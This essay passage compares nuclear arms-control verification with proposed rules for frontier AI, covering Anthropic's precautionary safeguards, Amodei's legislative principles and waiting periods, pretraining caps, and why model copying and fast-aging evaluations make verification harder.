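Iraq is the closest precedent for presuming a violation when a party cannot prove compliance. After 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to account for its banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret and could not document all of the destruction. In 2003 the United States and its allies treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded, but found no stockpiles. An innocent party may be unable to prove its innocence, so the presumption is a reasonable basis for precautions but should not be used to justify punishment.

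Anthropic has taken precautions on this basis. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't concluded that it did. The drawback of this approach is that some harmless models will carry expensive safeguards.

That cost may grow quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found that measurement is getting harder, and if that continues, the presumption might soon apply to every new model. Treating all new models with caution seems right if nobody can show that they are safe, even though a developer could say that the threshold would then mean nothing. It would also give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests.

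### Who wants such rules now?

The most prominent proposal comes from Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, the company whose policy has changed most. On 30 November 2026 he listed five principles for legislation, which *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes in more detail. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even internal training. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

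These principles would give inspectors legal rights and cover models that never reach the public. Their effect would depend largely on when the government could step in. In November Amodei wrote of models that pose an "unacceptable risk". In October, however, Anthropic had reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That limit would leave no safety margin, because the government would have to wait until a danger was imminent.

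For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company can use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If a company produced a new model every 60 days and made no progress while it waited, the cycle would stretch to 74 days, slowing it by about a fifth. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Two weeks is also much shorter than the year negotiators wanted for Iran. Kaplan would pair the waiting period with his proposed set of measures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Amodei also says Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

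Larsen and colleagues want faster and broader limits. They support OpenAI's proposed cap on pretraining loss, even though they think companies could game it, because a common standard would give everyone something to improve. They share part of Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning, since they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. But they conclude that the cap is incomplete, while Kaplan thinks it could make things worse. They also want a third party to judge compliance, which OpenAI's proposal did not specify.

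Larsen and colleagues worry mainly about what happens when a cap ends. If companies keep finding better algorithms but can't use them, the unused improvements build up, and a company that broke the cap could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on algorithms too. Iran's deal had a similar weakness, because Iran kept thousands of surplus centrifuges in monitored storage. Amodei's waiting period would not restrict most research on algorithms, and he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

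Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to verify such commitments. That doubt applies most to detailed numerical limits and much less to definitions with dates attached and double reporting, which need no new science.

### Where the comparison breaks

A state that breaks a nuclear limit still has to build each weapon, so other governments may have months to react, but someone could copy a one-terabyte AI model in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a banned training run only after someone has copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Remedies therefore have to work before or during training, which favours early triggers and continuous records over an inspection at the end.

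A model can also become more capable after it has passed its tests, because users can give it better tools or let it reason for longer without a new training run. A stored warhead's yield doesn't grow in this way. A developer would have to repeat its tests when the tools around a model improve, but it can't withdraw the model once it has published the weights.

Companies also make these commitments unilaterally. A superpower that loosened its reading of a treaty risked losing the other side's restraint, but if Anthropic loosens its policy, that does not release OpenAI from any obligation to it. Even a treaty might not fully solve this. Daley notes that some arms control agreements depended on both sides accepting rough parity, while a country that expects a lasting lead from AI has little reason to accept a limit.

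AI tests become outdated within a year or two, whereas a kiloton is the same now as it was in 1974. Daley considers training compute defensible to monitor for now, but not permanently. Developers therefore have to update their measures to keep them useful, which conflicts with the advice to fix definitions in advance. A developer can reduce this conflict by running the old and new measures on the same models for a while before retiring the old one. The overlap makes a self-serving change easier to spot, but someone still has to decide which score on the new test indicates as much danger as the old limit.
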